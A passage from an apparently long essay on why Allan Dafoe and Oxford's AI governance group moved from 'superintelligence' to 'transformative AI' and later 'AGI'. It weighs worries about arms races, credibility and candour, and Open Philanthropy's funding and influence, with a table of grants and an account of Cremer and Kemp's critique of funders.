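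He made some of his choices more for clarity. In the NIPS slides he recommended precise indicators of AI progress and noted that this perhaps ruled out "AGI". He also rejected "better than all humans at all tasks" as an early indicator, presumably because so much would have happened before a machine met that standard. On the podcast he explained that when the group said "transformative AI", it often meant that it was focusing on the highest-stakes problems, possibly several decades away. "Superintelligence" also made people think of conscious robots, an idea he had to dismiss before he could say anything else. But Muehlhauser found that readers misunderstood "transformative" too, taking it to mean new factories and software.

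The third motive, avoiding harm from the message itself, appears in Dafoe's remarks about arms races. He told Wiblin that talk of a race can help to cause one, and described how:

1. One government hears that a rival regards AI as decisive for military power.
2. It may doubt this itself, but it now has to worry about the risks the rival will take.
3. It prepares accordingly, and the rival sees the preparations as evidence of a race.

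Dafoe's example was Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Newspapers repeated it widely, and national security experts took it seriously. According to Dafoe, Putin said it off the cuff while commenting on children's science projects, and also said that Russia would share its AI with the world. Dafoe preferred a quotation from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, about avoiding a "harmful race to the finish" in which developers neglect safety. He thought it expressed the problem without frightening other countries' security officials, and he used it in Boston, at NIPS and in the interview.

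This was a rule about tone, and Dafoe still discussed the subject. In a profile on the University of Oxford's website, he named a race between great powers as one of the most salient challenges in AI. On the podcast, his fellow guest, Jessica Cussins of the Future of Life Institute, quoted Putin's remark without the context that Dafoe thought important. Dafoe spoke next and called the race the most important issue to work on over the coming decades.

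The argument would apply even more strongly to superintelligence. A government that expects the first superintelligence to bring control of the world has more reason to race than one that expects better logistics and translation. Dafoe did not draw that conclusion in the interview, so one can only infer that it influenced his choice of words. That motive would also be hard to distinguish from a wish for credibility, because both give a speaker reason to be more careful with officials than with friends.

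### Ordinary communication or concealment

The podcast provides the best evidence that Dafoe was only communicating sensibly. He told listeners that one could begin with *Superintelligence* and imagine AI as capable as people in general, or begin with the narrow AI of the near future, and he openly chose the second. He also mentioned Bostrom and his book to explain why the governance group was based at FHI. A listener who wanted the more alarming version could find it in the podcast itself, in the agenda published the same month, or in the public transcript of the Boston talk.

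The nearer dangers were not a pretext either, since Dafoe warned effective altruists as well as outsiders that even existing AI could pose extreme risks. If he believed this, he had no reason to begin with superintelligence when he spoke to people who doubted it would ever exist.

The case for concealment starts with his remarks on publicity. In Boston he asked what media strategy FHI should have when a self-driving car next crashed or when truck drivers lost their jobs on a large scale. He called these important near-term issues but also "sites for having conversations about longer-term issues". Together with Brundage's advice about gaining credibility, this suggests that some near-term work served as a way to start discussing the longer term. An official who hires an adviser on driverless cars might reasonably want to know that the adviser sees the job as preparation for dealing with superintelligent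 machines.

Dafoe's own arguments also support candour. He said on the podcast that countries need their citizens' trust to develop AI successfully. People may trust an expert less if they later discover that he left out his worst fear. In his slides for safety specialists, Dafoe quoted the physicist Leo Szilard on a disagreement with Enrico Fermi in 1939. Fermi thought there was a 10% chance that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, and considered it conservative to play this down. Szilard considered it conservative to assume that it would happen and take precautions. If Szilard was right, a speaker who omits a 5% chance of human extinction may protect his reputation, but he is not being cautious.

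In a later interview with Dafoe, which 80,000 Hours published in 2025, Rob Wiblin described a democratic objection from Pause AI, a campaign to halt the development of the most powerful systems. Its supporters are angry because they think companies are exposing everyone to a possible disaster without asking them. Wiblin was talking about companies, but the objection also applies to how researchers speak in public, because people cannot consent to a risk they have never heard of. Dafoe replied that public concern deserved a serious response, that many people were worried about jobs and other near-term effects, and that the press, non-profits and government agencies already gave the public some influence. He wanted scientists and policymakers to reach a consensus on safeguards.

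Dafoe published his worst fears under his own name, so "concealment" is too strong a word for most of this record. But very few people who watch a short video go on to read a research agenda. For those who don't, the omission in the Big Think video was substantive, whoever made the final cut.

### After superintelligence became a common word

By 2026 the heads of AI companies, government officials and state media were talking openly about superintelligence. People who had avoided the word only because it sounded eccentric could use it again, but anyone who had avoided it for fear of a race would have more reason to be careful, because governments had started to listen.

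Dafoe's 2025 interview is an early and imperfect test, because internal references suggest that he recorded it in late 2024. By then he was at Google DeepMind, and his main term had become "AGI". When asked about the concept, he said that people sometimes proposed "transformative AI" instead, and added, "I don't think that's adequate." He explained that a narrow system could transform the economy or cause a catastrophe without being generally intelligent, so the term does not pick out general intelligence, which he considered important in its own right.

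In 2018 Dafoe saw an advantage in a term that covered narrow systems, because nobody knew which abilities would matter most. In 2025 he said that "transformative AI" usually meant an economic impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, a higher threshold than the one in his agenda.

He had helped to write a paper that defines levels of AGI, partly to answer the complaint that nobody knew what the term meant. In the interview he defined AGI as AI that is better than humans at most tasks, and recommended comparing it with people skilled at each task. He did not want to require that it be better at every task, because a few might remain hard to automate long after the main effects had occurred. This definition addresses the imprecision that had bothered him at NIPS.

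The term changed even though the audience stayed the same. Wiblin interviewed Dafoe for the same podcast in both years, and Dafoe had already spoken freely about superintelligence to its listeners. But his employer and the technology had changed. Before joining DeepMind, he had advised Hassabis and the company's co-founder Shane Legg on what he described as AGI safety, governance and strategy. Large language models had also given him a new reason to care about generality. The best model for poetry was often the best for history and email too, because what a model learns from one subject helps it with others. In 2017 he had expected narrow abilities to arrive first in fields with plenty of data or high stakes.

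Dafoe did not mention superintelligence or human extinction in the 2025 interview, although he discussed "extreme risks" and AI that improves itself. A fear of provoking a race could explain this, as could a company's caution about what its staff say in public. Some other Oxford authors were less reserved by then. MacAskill and Moorhouse, and Davidson and Houlden, put "intelligence explosion" in the titles of papers published that year.

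## Whether funders brought about the change

Funders, like employers, can influence the language researchers use. While the Oxford group was changing its language, its largest funder was Open Philanthropy, which had introduced the term "transformative AI". Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, began as a partnership with Good Ventures, the charitable foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

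### The grants

These are the main grants that Open Philanthropy recommended for FHI, Dafoe and GovAI.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---:|---|
| March 2017 | FHI | £1,620,452 ($1,995,425) | Reserves and new junior staff |
| July 2017 | Yale, for Dafoe | $299,320 | Research on the global politics of advanced AI |
| July 2018 | Oxford, for Dafoe | £323,646 ($429,770) | The same research, after his move |
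| July 2018 | FHI | Up to £13,428,434 over three years | AI, biosecurity and long-term strategy |
| May 2020 | GovAI | $450,000 | Visits by two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher |
| By July 2022 | GovAI | $2,537,600 over two years | Research and training for newcomers to the field |
| June 2025 | GovAI | $2,800,000 | General support |

Open Philanthropy (2017) explained its March 2017 grant more fully than any of the others. FHI was then spending about £1 million a year, mostly from academic grants, which arrived irregularly. Its other funders included the European Research Council, the Leverhulme Trust, the Future of Life Institute and several individual donors. FHI planned to add £1 million of the grant to its unrestricted reserves, which were about £327,000, and spend the rest on junior staff. With larger reserves, it could offer people jobs without waiting to hear about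 its next grant application.

FHI became much more dependent on Open Philanthropy in July 2018. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* describes awards that could have reached almost £4.5 million a year. If FHI's other income had stayed at about £1 million, Open Philanthropy would have supplied around four-fifths of FHI's money. The true share was probably lower, because part of the award depended on successful hiring. By January 2021 the foundation had committed $12,250,810.

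Only some of that money was for Dafoe's programme, as the award also paid for biosecurity researchers and a training programme led by Owen Cotton-Barratt. Grants specifically for Dafoe or GovAI between 2017 and 2020 total about $1.18 million. In Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (December 2020), Luke Muehlhauser guessed that more than 90% of each of these grants supported AI governance. He guessed less than 35% for the general grants to FHI, which would add at most $5 million from the 2017 and 2018 awards.

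The gifts to Yale affected Dafoe's career more directly than their size suggests. Open Philanthropy paid for two full-time research assistants, travel and conferences, as well as salary, health insurance and relocation costs connected with his work in Oxford. Without this money he might have stayed at Yale or started in Oxford with no staff. The funder therefore probably affected where the research took place and how many people did it, whether or not it affected the terms they used.

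GovAI still depended heavily on Open Philanthropy after it left the university. According to the EA Forum, by July 2022 the foundation had given it nearly $3 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had contributed more than $600,000, and Effective Altruism Funds more than $170,000. Open Philanthropy again provided about four-fifths of the total. But most of this money came from the two-year grant, which Open Philanthropy made after its May 2020 support. By then, the group had been using the new vocabulary for about three years.

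### Reasons to suspect influence

The order of events fits the idea that funders brought about the change. Karnofsky defined transformative AI in 2016, FHI received its first large grant in March 2017, and Dafoe and Flynn were both using the term that year. In his 2018 agenda, Dafoe cites Karnofsky's definition and thanks both Karnofsky and Muehlhauser. It is unclear whether Dafoe gave his Boston talk before or after the July gift to Yale, but this matters little, since someone applying for a grant may adopt a funder's language before any money arrives.

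The 2017 grant page also includes criticisms that FHI could have treated as advice. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant, thought FHI had relatively little experience of policy analysis and advocacy, and that its limited expertise in machine learning and biotechnology might "reduce its credibility" on those subjects or cause it to miss important points. FHI staff reviewed the page before publication, so they knew about these doubts and that the foundation planned to ask whom they had hired and what the new staff had produced. Over the next three years FHI housed a growing team that wrote about export controls, standards and corporate law.

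But Dafoe joined FHI in the same year as the grant, and he was already working on international politics at Yale. A sensible director might also have wanted more policy experience even if no funder had mentioned it. The criticisms are therefore better evidence that Open Philanthropy welcomed the new subjects than that it caused the shift to them.

Another of Beckstead's reservations suggests how money could have broadened FHI's research without pressure on anyone. He believed Bostrom produced a substantial part of the institute's most important work, but Bostrom already had funding and gave junior researchers relatively little guidance. Additional money might therefore achieve much less per pound than the money FHI already had. Even a donor who valued Bostrom's work above everyone else's would have paid for other people, who had their own interests. The share of papers about superintelligence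 could then fall even if Bostrom wrote as much about it as before.

### Reasons to doubt that there was pressure

Beckstead regarded *Superintelligence* as FHI's most significant output and the best strategic analysis so far of the risks from advanced AI. He counted a possible increase in Bostrom's output among the grant's key potential benefits. A researcher trying to please this funder in 2017 therefore had good reason to write another paper about superintelligence.

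Dafoe also set a lower threshold for "transformative" than Karnofsky had, publishing it in August 2018, a month after FHI's largest award. Although the team had three years of funding, it probably still had reason to please its funder, because some of the money was conditional on hiring and Dafoe would presumably have wanted a renewal.

Open Philanthropy did not use the term in its own descriptions of this research. It described Dafoe's subject at Oxford as "the global politics of advanced artificial intelligence" and placed the grant in a programme on potential risks from advanced AI. Dafoe also used "advanced AI" with academics, but so many other people used the phrase that this is little evidence of the funder's influence.

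He also did not need careful public wording to reassure the foundation. It received many of the group's internal documents, which were franker, so it had less reason to judge the researchers by the vocabulary of their published papers.

If Open Philanthropy wanted more conventional policy work, it could also pay another organisation to do it. In 2019 it granted $55 million to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington, about 47 times the total set aside for Dafoe and GovAI between 2017 and 2020.

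### Muehlhauser's statement of priorities

Until December 2020 the foundation had published little about its priorities in AI governance, as Muehlhauser acknowledged in his statement that month. Before then, researchers who wanted to match its preferences would have had to rely mainly on private conversations, its other writing or its choice of grantees.

Muehlhauser began with a success from 1991, when the Soviet Union was breaking up and people feared that its nuclear weapons would fall into the wrong hands. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force, and its report impressed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Later that year they introduced a bill to help the former Soviet states secure and destroy their weapons. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

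According to his footnotes, Ash Carter, who led the report and presented it to the senators, later recalled that they and their staff were already working on a similar scheme. The foundations may therefore have improved or sped up a law that somebody would have proposed anyway. It is just as hard to say what Dafoe would have written without Open Philanthropy's money.

Muehlhauser wanted to fund work that would make good outcomes from transformative AI more likely, but he often could not tell whether reaching a particular "intermediate goal" would help or harm. He called this "sign uncertainty". Tighter regulation in America and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, but it might also give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Faster progress in AI might increase economic growth and so make politics less of a contest over fixed resources, or it might leave less time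 to prepare for dangerous systems.

In a footnote he compared two possible grants of $1 million:

| Grant | No effect | 100 units of benefit | 100 units of harm | Expected benefit | Cost per unit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| May achieve nothing | 60% | 40% | 0% | 40 units | $25,000 |
| May do harm | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20 units | $50,000 |

The expected benefit of the safer grant is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, and that of the risky grant is 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units. Both have the same chance of a large success, and the risky grant is twice as likely to help as to harm, but each unit of its expected benefit costs twice as much. A foundation willing to pay no more than $40,000 per unit would reject the risky grant. The comparison matters to Open Philanthropy because it practises "hits-based giving", accepting many failures for the sake of a few great successes. It can tolerate a grant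 that has no effect more easily than one that does damage.

The same numbers help explain why such a funder would pay for research before policy. Suppose a study could reveal in advance whether the risky grant would do harm. The foundation would then make the grant in only 80% of cases, spending $800,000 on average, and still expect 40 units of benefit. It could pay up to $200,000 for the study and still spend no more than $25,000 per unit. Real studies are never this conclusive, but the calculation shows how research can have value even when it recommends no policy.

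Muehlhauser named GovAI as a grantee whose research could help show which intermediate goals were worth pursuing, and as an example of field-building. Both aims fit Dafoe's essay on impact, published three months earlier. Muehlhauser said the foundation's priorities overlapped with the essay's but were not identical.

The resemblance could come from influence in either direction. In 2018 Open Philanthropy was already paying for a training programme at FHI, two years before Dafoe published his case for field-building. But Muehlhauser cited Dafoe, and the foundation later gave GovAI a larger grant to develop a "talent pipeline". Dafoe partly blamed the product model's popularity on the need to persuade funders, so it would be odd to read his essay simply as something a funder had ordered.

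Muehlhauser said that much of what the foundation supported would concern "more immediate, tractable issues", provided that the work had a decent chance of improving the outcome of transformative AI. Grantees did not have to care about transformative AI themselves. A lawyer could therefore receive money to study export controls without using the foundation's vocabulary or sharing its fears.

This gave researchers a financial reason to choose near-term subjects, but much less reason to change the terms they used. The policy is weak evidence about the papers of 2018 and 2019, which came out before the statement. If Open Philanthropy did influence the group, it probably affected the choice of projects more than the switch from "superintelligence" to "transformative AI".

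### Four kinds of influence

Funders can affect research by giving orders, by choosing whom to support, by having preferences that researchers try to anticipate, or by exchanging ideas with researchers in their social circle, and each of these would leave different evidence.

Open Philanthropy's published accounts contain no sign that it made payment depend on what researchers studied or said. The only condition it mentioned publicly was successful hiring, under the 2018 award. But the accounts are short and grantees checked them, so they would be unlikely to include an embarrassing instruction. Evidence of such a condition would be a contract clause, a letter asking for changes, or a payment withheld after a disagreement.

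A foundation that supports people who already expect gradual progress can make their views more common among those who can afford to do research, without changing anybody's mind. The best test of this would compare what successful and rejected applicants had written before they applied, but Muehlhauser's list of 37 grants includes only successful applications. By the end of 2017, four of them were mainly for AI governance, including one to Dafoe at Yale and one for Robin Hanson's work at George Mason University. The foundation had also begun supporting Grace's project, AI Impacts. It thus funded two sceptics about sudden takeoff while also supporting Bostrom's institute, which suggests that it wanted to support several views more than it wanted to replace one with another.

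Beckstead listed "values aligned with effective altruism" among FHI's strengths. Selecting by moral outlook in this way may have left the group's opinions less varied than the subjects it studied.

Anticipation is harder to detect because the funder doesn't have to do anything. A researcher can guess what will win a grant and drop an idea before anyone else sees it. Useful evidence would include early drafts, private messages, and grant proposals that describe the same project differently from the published paper. A comparison between researchers on secure academic salaries and colleagues whose jobs depended on Open Philanthropy grants would also help. If only the second group changed its language, that would suggest anticipation. No public source contains this comparison for GovAI.

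If the change came from shared ideas, funders and researchers would have borrowed from each other, and people who received no money would have borrowed too. There is more evidence of this than of funders ordering the change or researchers anticipating what funders wanted. Dafoe adapted Karnofsky's definition, Muehlhauser cited Dafoe's essay, and researchers outside the group changed the definition again.

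These influences can also work together. A foundation that pays for conferences and hires helps decide who belongs to the group, and its members may later sincerely agree. The agreement between Dafoe and Karnofsky is therefore consistent with both selection and free discussion, and only earlier writing or records of rejected applicants could show how much each contributed.

### Critics of philanthropic influence

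The best-known criticism from inside this community was *Democratising Risk* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer, who worked at FHI, and Luke Kemp, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated research on existential risk. By this they meant the combined beliefs that people should explore ways of becoming more than human, that morality requires as much total well-being as possible, and that the far future usually matters most. They thought that relatively few people shared this outlook but that it appeared to "resonate with key funders", and gave Karnofsky as an example.

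Cremer and Kemp showed how much of the field's money came from a few rich people. FHI had received over $14 million from Open Philanthropy, as well as money from Elon Musk, who had also given $10 million to launch the Future of Life Institute, another of FHI's funders. FHI's sources of income were therefore not entirely independent of one another. The remedies Cremer and Kemp proposed included a wider range of researchers and assemblies of ordinary citizens to judge policies.

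The paper does not discuss GovAI. If funders favoured astronomical numbers of future lives and a technological utopia, as it argues, researchers who wanted to please them should have written more about superintelligence, but Dafoe's team wrote about standards and public opinion instead. The critique does suggest a kind of influence that a study of vocabulary could miss. Cremer and Kemp complained that the field rarely considered stopping dangerous technologies, and GovAI's best-known proposals from these years, such as the Windfall Clause, took continued AI development for granted. Donors' enthusiasm for technology might be one reason, though a belief that nobody could stop AI would have had the same effect.

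In a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer described how people had reacted to drafts of the paper. She wrote that some reviewers had tried to prevent its publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Senior scholars told her and Kemp privately that people who criticised central figures could lose their grants. She added, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted," but thought the fear alone had a "chilling effect" on research.

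Several people who made or influenced grants replied. One wrote that such criticism would not count against the two critics or their institutions in any decision he made. Another said that whoever had predicted anger from funders "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds expressed interest in paying for critiques of popular ideas. These assurances about how funders meant to behave are useful, but they don't disprove the chilling effect, which depends on what researchers expect. They also came after the Oxford group had changed its language.

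Other readers were less sympathetic. One blamed the paper's hostile reception on its arguments, saying they covered too much and neglected obvious replies, and asked whether the threat to funding was "real or imagined". Commenters also disputed what donors owe to people who disagree with them. One pointed out that a Christian or animal-rights foundation may reasonably support people who share its aims. Another answered that a funder who continually judges researchers may start by requiring a shared aim and end up rewarding particular conclusions. The distinction matters for FHI because Beckstead valued its moral outlook, but there is no evidence that he required its researchers to agree about takeoff.

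Cremer and Kemp were able to publish their criticisms, and their paper reappeared in 2024 as a chapter in *An Anthology of Global Risk*. Other critics may never have written theirs down, but the evidence for this is mostly private testimony, which outsiders cannot check. None of what Cremer reported concerned Dafoe's team.

*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a later academic account by Campos and Schiff, gives more support to the idea that money changed the field's assumptions. It describes a "power shift" in 2015 and 2016 away from the circle around MIRI. The newcomers, including Karnofsky and Christiano, expected AI to improve more gradually and thought the technical problems were less hopeless. Open Philanthropy became the field's main grantmaker and had given $330 million by 2023. Campos and Schiff write that this allowed it to express its "strategic preferences and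 ideology" through training, conferences, fellowships and new organisations.

On this account the funder could have encouraged both doubts about takeoff and research on a wider range of dangers. The dates fit, since Karnofsky's programme began shortly before Dafoe's. But Campos and Schiff do not discuss GovAI or compare researchers before and after a grant, and they treat FHI mainly as a home of the older views, which Open Philanthropy helped to sustain along with MIRI. Their dates are also not fully reliable, since they place the founding of FHI in 2003 rather than 2005 and the publication of *Superintelligence* in 2013 rather than 2014.

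Their warning about dependence on a handful of donors is stronger. The collapse of the cryptocurrency businessman Sam Bankman-Fried's companies in 2022 showed how quickly a large donor could disappear. Researchers who depend on so few donors have reason to keep the remaining ones happy, even if nobody has asked them to. The concern still applies to GovAI, which received a further grant of $2.8 million in June 2025, according to Good Ventures' *GovAI*.

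### The funder's own change of name

Open Philanthropy renamed its programme "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" as "Navigating Transformative AI" in October 2025, long after the Oxford group had adopted the term "transformative AI". Its *AI Program Update* (2025) explained that some people had mistaken Open Philanthropy for an opponent of AI or of technology in general. Open Philanthropy still spent most of its AI money on preventing catastrophes, but it also wanted to support work on AI's greatest possible benefits, and thought a clearer name would serve its audiences better.

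The foundation said that reputation was one reason it changed its own wording, and that its priorities had stayed the same. This shows that an organisation can rename its work for an audience without changing its beliefs. But the foundation's explanation is poor evidence about Oxford seven years earlier, when the foundation was using the older programme name for its grants to Dafoe.

The term "transformative AI" has since spread to subjects that have little to do with controlling a superintelligence. In June 2026 Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) advertised a call from Coefficient Giving titled "Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI". The foundation expected to spend $10–30 million on research, policy and training to help AI improve people's health, particularly in low- and middle-income countries.
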